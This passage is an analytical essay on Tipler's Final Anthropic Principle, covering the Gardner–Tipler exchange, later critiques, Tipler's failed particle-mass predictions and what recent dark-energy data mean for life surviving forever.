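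When Tipler discusses extraterrestrials, he often attributes other people's arguments to Gardner. He attacks "Gardner's slogan" about absence of evidence, which Gardner had quoted from Sagan and Newman. He also rejects "Gardner's claim" that Tipler had misunderstood evolution, which was Gould's charge, and says that the evolutionists G. G. Simpson and Ernst Mayr had assured him in letters that it was false. Gardner plainly sympathised with the critics, and called Sagan "understandably infuriated". But Tipler also says that Gardner considers intelligent machines a fantasy and seems to think that evolution ended with *Homo sapiens*. Gardner says neither in his review. He calls the FAP a fantasy, but doesn't discuss whether machines could think.

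The letter then extends the book's case for the rights of machines. Sagan thought that an advanced civilisation would stop self-reproducing machines from spreading through the galaxy. Tipler objects that an intelligent machine would be a person, and that nobody has any more right to restrict the reproduction of people with metallic skin than of people with black skin. Even if he is right that a civilisation ought not to stop the machines, his argument that we are alone also requires that it *would* not stop them. People have often restricted others without any right to.

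### From "must" to "permit"

Tipler protests that Gardner made the FAP sound more speculative than it is. According to the letter, the FAP "merely hypothesizes that the laws of physics are benign and permit" intelligent machines to exist for all future time.

According to the FAP in the book, intelligence must arise and will never die out. The version in the letter omits the first claim and weakens the second to say only that intelligence can survive forever. If our descendants destroyed themselves in a universe that could have supported them forever, and nobody else survived, the book's version would be false but the letter's would still be true.

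The weaker version also fits the proposed tests better. Barrow and Tipler had worked out some conditions necessary for endless life, such as particle states at ever higher energies. If those conditions fail, both versions are false. If they hold, we have learned only that one obstacle to endless life is absent, which is some evidence that the universe permits endless life but very little evidence that life must last forever.

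In another respect, Tipler's letter was bolder than the book, which had called the closure of the universe "only a weak prediction" of the FAP. Tipler now called closure a prediction without that qualification, and said the universe must also end at a single point of the c-boundary.

Tipler says that Gardner's derision came from three words in the footnote, and he gives each a plain meaning:

| Word | What it means in Tipler's letter |
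|---|---|
| Omnipresence | Life has spread through the entire universe. |
| Omnipotence | Life controls everything that can be controlled. |
| Omniscience | Life knows everything that can be known. |

Tipler asks what else these words could mean. In the footnote, a modern theologian "might wish" to use them, but now Tipler calls them the natural ones. The definitions are modest, though, because they don't specify how much can be controlled or known. If the laws of physics allowed life to control very little, life could be omnipotent in this sense and still be weak.

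Tipler adds that the Omega Point is both "transcendent to and immanent in" spacetime. It lies on the boundary of spacetime and so outside it, yet mathematically it corresponds to the whole collection of spacetime points. He says that all four properties follow from the mathematics of the FAP and were not assumed at the start. But the geometry of a single boundary point doesn't guarantee that any life reaches it. The book distinguishes the omega point of a dead universe from the Omega Point of a living one, and a dead universe's omega point would be just as transcendent and immanent in Tipler's sense.

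The letter ends by discussing Gardner's own religion. In *The Whys of a Philosophical Scrivener*, Gardner had called himself a fideist, someone who believes in God on faith without claiming proof. *Martin Gardner and Philosophy & Religion* quotes the remark that believing in a personal God without belonging to any religion is "a strange kind of a position to take." Tipler says that fideism is the real "metaphysics and fantasy", and that Gardner's true objection to the Omega Point is that it threatens to reunite science with religion.

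This may be a fair guess about Gardner's motives, but it doesn't support the FAP. Gardner never offered his belief in God as a hypothesis in physics, and the FAP would need evidence even if that belief were groundless.

Gardner's whole reply, printed beneath Tipler's letter, was "I'm speechless." But he could have responded to two things in the letter. Tipler had, without saying so, replaced the principle that Gardner was mocking with a weaker one, and he had named predictions that Gardner ignored in his review.

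### What others made of it

Earman finished his paper before Tipler's letter appeared. He places the truth about anthropic reasoning "not so much between as outside the extremes" of its supporters and critics. Earman is nearly as harsh as Gardner about the FAP, which he considers "unbridled and muddled speculation", but he recognises that it can be tested. He thinks this puts its supporters in "a no-win situation", because unfavourable results would refute the FAP, while favourable ones would confirm only that life will never die out, not that it *must* never die out.

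A physical law usually belongs to a theory that explains why things have to happen that way, so physicists can speak of laws even if experiments never show necessity directly. The FAP is backed only by the remark that life would otherwise have arisen for nothing. The physicist A. N. Schellekens asked what the "must" in the SAP is supposed to mean, and the same question applies to the FAP. Earman is even a little generous, since finding the right particles would show only that life *could* survive.

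Edwards thought that Gardner had "not inappropriately" renamed the principle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom complains in *Anthropic Bias* that Barrow and Tipler "compounded the terminological disorder" by inventing anthropic principles, some of which have little or nothing to do with selection effects. The FAP fits this description, which is why Gardner could accept the WAP as a truism and reject the FAP without contradicting himself.

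Gardner stood by the review, *WAP, SAP, PAP, and FAP*, and included it in his collection *The Night Is Large* (1996). He returned to Tipler in a 2008 *Skeptical Inquirer* article, "The Strange Case of Frank Jennings Tipler". In his late collection *When You Were a Tadpole and I Was a Fish*, he acknowledged that Tipler was a respected physicist but wrote that it was "hard to believe" that such a person existed. There he criticized *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) and *The Physics of Christianity* (2007), and was especially struck by Tipler's proposal that there are genes for original sin.

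## Has later cosmology refuted the principle?

In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported on distant type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that all reach nearly the same peak brightness, so one that looks fainter must be farther away. These supernovae were fainter than they would have been if gravity were slowing the expansion of the universe, so the expansion had to be speeding up. The simplest explanation was a positive cosmological constant, which Barrow and Tipler had said would make endless survival impossible.

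Ćirković and Bostrom worked out what this meant for the FAP. They dropped the claim that intelligence had to arise and kept only the claim that intelligent information processing never dies out once it exists. This could mean that at least one civilisation lasts for ever, or that civilisations come and go but there is always another. They tested the first version, which is more relevant to the fate of our own descendants.

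Ćirković and Bostrom took the energy of empty space to be about 70 per cent of the total density in a flat universe. The expansion of such a universe becomes exponential, and a horizon surrounds every observer. Galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together drift across it, until only the local supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, remains within reach. Its stars and gas can supply only a finite amount of energy. They concluded that the single-universe form of the FAP "can be considered refuted".

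This follows if the energy of empty space keeps its present value forever. Supernova observations can't show that it will, because they only measure how the universe expanded in the past.

In some theories of inflation, our universe is one of many regions that keep forming. Ćirković and Bostrom also consider whether a civilisation could escape to a younger region through a wormhole, a hypothetical tunnel between distant parts of spacetime. But if such migration is possible and regions have been forming for long enough, some civilisations should be far older than ours, which raises the question of why none of them has arrived here.

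They suggest that new regions may form faster than anyone can colonise them. If $N_C$ is the number of colonised regions and $N_D$ the number of all regions, their condition is

$$\frac{dN_C}{dt}<\frac{dN_D}{dt}$$

They say the colonised fraction would then become negligible, but the condition is too weak. If civilisations always colonised regions at half the rate at which new regions formed, the fraction would approach one half. For it to become negligible, the ratio of the two rates has to fall towards zero. Nobody knows either rate, so the escape remains possible, but it requires both a way to travel between universes and a reason why we see no travellers.

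### Life in an expanding universe

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Krauss and Starkman calculate that if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, light from everything outside the local supercluster will be stretched by a factor of more than 5,000 in about 150 billion years, and by the same factor again in each later period of that length. After a little over two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays from outside will have wavelengths longer than the horizon, and nobody will be able to detect them.

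The horizon also gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature. This defeats Dyson's plan of living ever more slowly in ever greater cold, because nothing can stay colder than its surroundings without using energy for refrigeration. At the density Krauss and Starkman assume, the temperature is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K. By the formula Barrow and Tipler used for the energy needed to process each bit, a civilisation that turned the whole Earth into energy could process only a finite number of bits, about 10⁹⁴ at that temperature, compared with 10⁶⁴ at today's 3 K.

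Krauss and Starkman go further and argue that life can't last for ever in any universe that keeps expanding. Matter thins out faster than a machine can gather it, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. A civilisation that hibernates needs an alarm clock to wake it, and every alarm clock eventually fails. A finite machine has a finite memory, so it must either erase old records, which uses energy, or rearrange the same data for ever.

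Several physicists resisted this broader claim. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that his argument survives if life uses analogue computers, which work with continuously varying quantities instead of digits, though not if the acceleration continues. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), Freese and Kinney considered forms of dark energy (whatever drives the acceleration) that thin out as space expands. Physicists describe dark energy by $w$, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 for a cosmological constant. If $w$ is constant and even slightly greater than −1, the horizon keeps growing and its temperature falls as $1/t$, where $t$ is the age of the universe. Dyson's hibernating creatures need to cool only a little faster than $t^{-1/3}$, so the background would no longer stop them. Freese and Kinney answer the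 claim that a finite machine must run down by arguing that a growing horizon keeps making lower energy states available, though they call this answer speculative.

Even so, their universe wouldn't meet Barrow and Tipler's condition that stored information must grow without limit. As long as the expansion accelerates, a civilisation can't acquire new material for its memory. It could compute for ever but store only a finite number of memories, so "any individual is doomed to mortality".

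Barrow himself later found a more hopeful case. Barrow and Hervik, in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* (2003), studied open universes that expand at slightly different rates in different directions. Life could run an engine on the resulting temperature differences, as in the collapsing universe of the 1986 book. If the engine's efficiency falls as $t^{-\gamma}$, the total amount of information it can process grows as

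$$I\propto t^{\delta-\gamma}\quad(\gamma<\delta),\qquad I\propto\ln t\quad(\gamma=\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number that depends on the radiation. Both totals become infinite, even though the efficiency falls towards zero. The difference between directions can be as small as one likes, provided it isn't zero.

This weakens both Krauss and Starkman's general claim and Tipler's insistence on a closed universe, because Krauss and Starkman hadn't counted the energy of the uneven expansion. But Barrow and Hervik calculate only how much information life could process, not whether its memory could keep growing. Their result also requires infinite space and no positive cosmological constant, because such a constant would smooth out the differences too quickly. So theorists disagree about expanding universes in general, but they agree that life confined to a universe with a permanent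 positive cosmological constant must end.

### Tipler's forecasts

Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) kept the closed universe and added the resurrection of the dead. Tipler argues that just before the Omega Point, computers will be able to simulate everyone who has ever lived, down to the quantum state. He holds that a perfect simulation of a person *is* that person, so we will all live again, in something like heaven. John Leslie, in the *London Review of Books*, found the book fascinating but doubted that future beings could recover the necessary information, since much of it gets scrambled when light scatters. He also questioned Tipler's idea that only universes with observers truly exist. The philosopher Graham Oppy, in Internet Infidels' *Tipler*, objects that a simulation represents a person without being one, just as a simulated body contains no flesh and blood. Tipler also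 suggests that the computer could simulate every possible person, which would remove the need to recover our records but would not answer Oppy's objection.

The book made much more precise predictions than the 1986 one:

| Forecast in 1994 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The top quark has a mass of 185 ± 20 GeV. | Correct: experiments gave 175 ± 6 GeV. |
| The Higgs boson has a mass of 220 ± 20 GeV. | Wrong: it is 125 GeV. |
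| The Hubble constant, the present rate of expansion, is at most 45 kilometres per second per megaparsec. | Wrong: it is about 70. |
| The universe is closed. | Undecided: space is very nearly flat. |
| The universe will end in a single point. | Nobody can test this directly today. |

The top quark is the heaviest known elementary particle. Its measured mass in the table comes from *Standard Model Couplings with $\alpha^{-1}=137 \pm 9$ from Multiple Point Criticality*. Tipler's successful prediction of the mass is less impressive than it looks because, by his own account, experiments had limited it to between about 110 and 200 GeV by September 1992. His range covered almost two fifths of that interval, so a guess would have had a fair chance of being right.

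The Higgs boson is the particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. Tipler wanted life to use this field to slow the collapse while it moved its records out of ordinary matter, which would soon be too hot to hold them. He calculated that a heavier Higgs boson would give a better chance of success, so he chose the greatest mass that would keep the known laws stable. But even on his own assumptions, life would need only a mass that was good enough, not the best possible one.

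The economist Steven Landsburg pointed out that Tipler's prediction was about to fail in the Big Questions post *This Particular God, at Least, Appears to Be Dead* (2011), when the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was closing in on a mass of 125 GeV. One reader commented that the collider had already ruled out a Higgs boson between about 128 and 600 GeV. Another cited a 2002 interview in which Tipler had lowered his forecast to 190 GeV, which was also in the excluded range. The searches were for the Higgs boson Tipler had predicted, the single one in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. The true mass differs from his original figure by nearly five times his stated margin. By contrast, *Simple Mass Estimate for Resonance(s) being 6 Top plus 6 Anti top* (2016) recalls a 1996 forecast of 135 ± 10 GeV, based on a principle unrelated to the survival of life.

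In an interview with the science writer John Horgan, *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (Horgan 2024), Tipler says that most of his predictions failed because he had expected the universe to accelerate while it was contracting. He calls this "The worst mistake of my life!" The failures refute the detailed scheme in the book, but they don't show that life can't survive in some other way. Oppy had already objected that the particle masses would be compatible with a universe that had no Omega Point.

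### Must life survive?

In 1994 Tipler was still assuming that life would last. Walker (1994), in *Tipler's Physics of Immortality*, complained that Tipler used this assumption to dismiss almost any difficulty. For instance, Tipler argues that quantum fluctuations can't destroy life near the end because his boundary condition requires life to be there. Walker remarks that one could guarantee the Second Coming on Easter Day 2001 in the same way. Tipler told Horgan that the book "merely investigated the consequences" of survival, and that he could now prove from the laws of physics that life would survive.

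Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, outlines the proof:

1. Quantum mechanics is unitary, meaning that the complete state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every other time. Information is therefore never lost.
2. Stephen Hawking argued that black holes evaporate, and that a black hole which evaporated completely would destroy information. In a universe that expanded for ever, all of them would evaporate completely. The universe must therefore end before this happens, in a final singularity.
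3. If event horizons formed near the end, the Bekenstein limit would force the information inside them to fall to zero as they shrank. Entropy would fall to zero too, but the second law of thermodynamics says that it can't decrease. So there are no event horizons.
4. Without event horizons, the universe must be closed and must end in a single point.
5. An unguided universe would be infinitely unlikely to end this way, and the second law rules out such an unlikely development. Only life could guide the collapse, so life must survive to the end.

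Tipler admits that his theory would be false if the acceleration continued for ever, but he proposes that our descendants will stop it. In his account, the Standard Model contains a large positive cosmological constant, which the energy of the Higgs field would cancel exactly if the field were in its lowest state. But the universe contains more matter than antimatter, and he thinks this keeps the field slightly above that state, leaving a small part of the constant uncancelled to drive the acceleration.

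Tipler predicts that civilisations that need more energy will learn to convert matter entirely into energy, whereas fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 per cent of its mass as energy. As the matter disappears, the Higgs field will settle, the expansion will stop accelerating and the universe will recollapse. This conversion would have to happen everywhere, but our descendants could never travel beyond about 10 billion light years. Tipler therefore concludes that other intelligent species must exist, roughly one in each region of that size.

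This makes his theory depend on a great many species, most of which could never communicate with one another before the acceleration stopped. Each would have to arise, survive and burn up its matter soon enough. Tipler believes they will because he thinks the universe must recollapse, so his theory depends on the proof that it must.

The argument's second step is doubtful. The astronomer Martin Rees told Tipler at a conference that he and many other physicists don't accept that evaporating black holes destroy information. Hawking gave up the claim in 2004. If the information escapes with the radiation, black holes can evaporate completely without breaking any law, and the universe doesn't have to end. Tipler replies that rival solutions need new laws of physics, while his own uses only known ones. His solution supposes that event horizons don't exist, so no information is trapped behind them.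 But this assumes what the third step was supposed to prove.

The third step depends on which version of Bekenstein's entropy limit is correct. Tipler (2008), in *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model*, acknowledges that Bekenstein came to accept Raphael Bousso's new version, which doesn't make the entropy vanish near a singularity with horizons, but Tipler thinks the original was right. If Bousso is right, horizons near the end of the universe would not conflict with the second law, and the argument against them fails.

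Even if we grant the first four steps, the argument doesn't show that life has to survive. The fifth step is that life makes an infinitely unlikely ending likely because life needs that ending, but needing something doesn't make it happen. The step works only if life is present throughout the universe and able to steer it, and Tipler's evidence for this is that he knows of no other process that could remove the horizons. An exceptional starting state could also remove them. He might object that such a state would be infinitely improbable, but then it would be just as reasonable to conclude that one of the earlier steps is wrong.

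Tipler also calls unitarity a form of teleology, since the final state of the universe fixes everything before it, but this would be equally true if the final state were lifeless. He no longer simply assumes that life survives, as he did in 1994, but his derivation relies on disputed physics, and its last step takes life's success for granted.

Tipler offers a test of a related idea. He thinks the background radiation that fills space may consist of a field closely related to light, and calculates that a graphite filter 29 nanometres thick would then let through 39 per cent more of it. He told Horgan that he had built an apparatus with money from the investor Peter Thiel and had seen the expected signal every time. A confirmed signal would support his account of the early universe, but not the claim that life will direct how the universe ends.

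### If dark energy is fading

The strongest argument against the FAP depends on dark energy staying constant, and recent observations give some reason to doubt that it does. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona maps millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred distance between galaxies, which astronomers use as a ruler to measure how fast space was expanding at different times. DESI released results from its second data set in 2025.

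Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, finds a mild mismatch between the standard model, which has a cosmological constant, and these data combined with the background radiation. Claims that dark energy changes also depend on supernovae, and small errors in comparing the brightness of near and distant ones can look like a change. Zhang, Xu and Sang (2025), in *Reconstruction of dark energy using DESI DR2*, reconstructed the history of the expansion without assuming a model of dark energy. The expansion rate agreed with a cosmological constant within the usual margin of error, but the way the rate changed over roughly the last 3.5 billion years did not.

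Cosmologists often describe a changing dark energy by $w=w_0+w_a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the size of the universe relative to today. A cosmological constant has $w_0=-1$ and $w_a=0$. *Bounce Inflation with Dynamical Dark Energy in Light of DESI DR2* (2026) quotes $w_0\approx-0.89$, with an uncertainty of about 0.06, and $w_a=-0.17\pm0.46$ for DESI combined with one large collection of supernovae. The first value hints that dark energy is now thinning out. If the central values were exact and the formula held in the future, the expansion would stop accelerating when distances had grown about fourfold. But given its uncertainty, $w_a$ could easily be positive, and dark energy would then grow stronger. The formula is also just a convenient summary of the past, so it is a poor guide to the distant future.

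Fading would not by itself make the universe recollapse. The rate of expansion $H$ obeys

$$H^2=\frac{8\pi G}{3}\left(\rho_m+\rho_d\right)-\frac{kc^2}{a^2}$$

Here $\rho_m$ and $\rho_d$ are the densities of matter and dark energy, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ is the speed of light. The number $k$ is positive if space is closed and zero if it is flat. Expansion can turn into contraction only if the right-hand side falls to zero. In flat space it never does while both densities are positive, however small they become. Recollapse therefore requires either closed space, with dark energy that thins out faster than $1/a^2$, or dark energy whose density becomes negative.

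A slightly negative dark energy density would be enough to reverse the expansion. If matter makes up 30 per cent of today's density and dark energy eventually settles at minus 1 per cent of it, the two would cancel when distances were about 3.1 times as large as they are now, because matter thins out as $1/a^3$. The universe would then start to contract. The DESI data do not show that dark energy will become negative, but theorists can construct models in which it does.

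Recollapse would remove the permanent acceleration on which Ćirković and Bostrom based their refutation, so the FAP would again be an open question. But the universe might still not end in an Omega Point, because only a closed universe can have one, and negative dark energy would make even an infinite, flat universe collapse. Even in a closed universe, life would have to steer the collapse. Tipler calculates that for light to go round the universe just once in one direction, space must shrink by a factor of about 70 in that direction while hardly changing in the others. An early recollapse might also leave life too little time to spread through the whole universe before it had to start steering.
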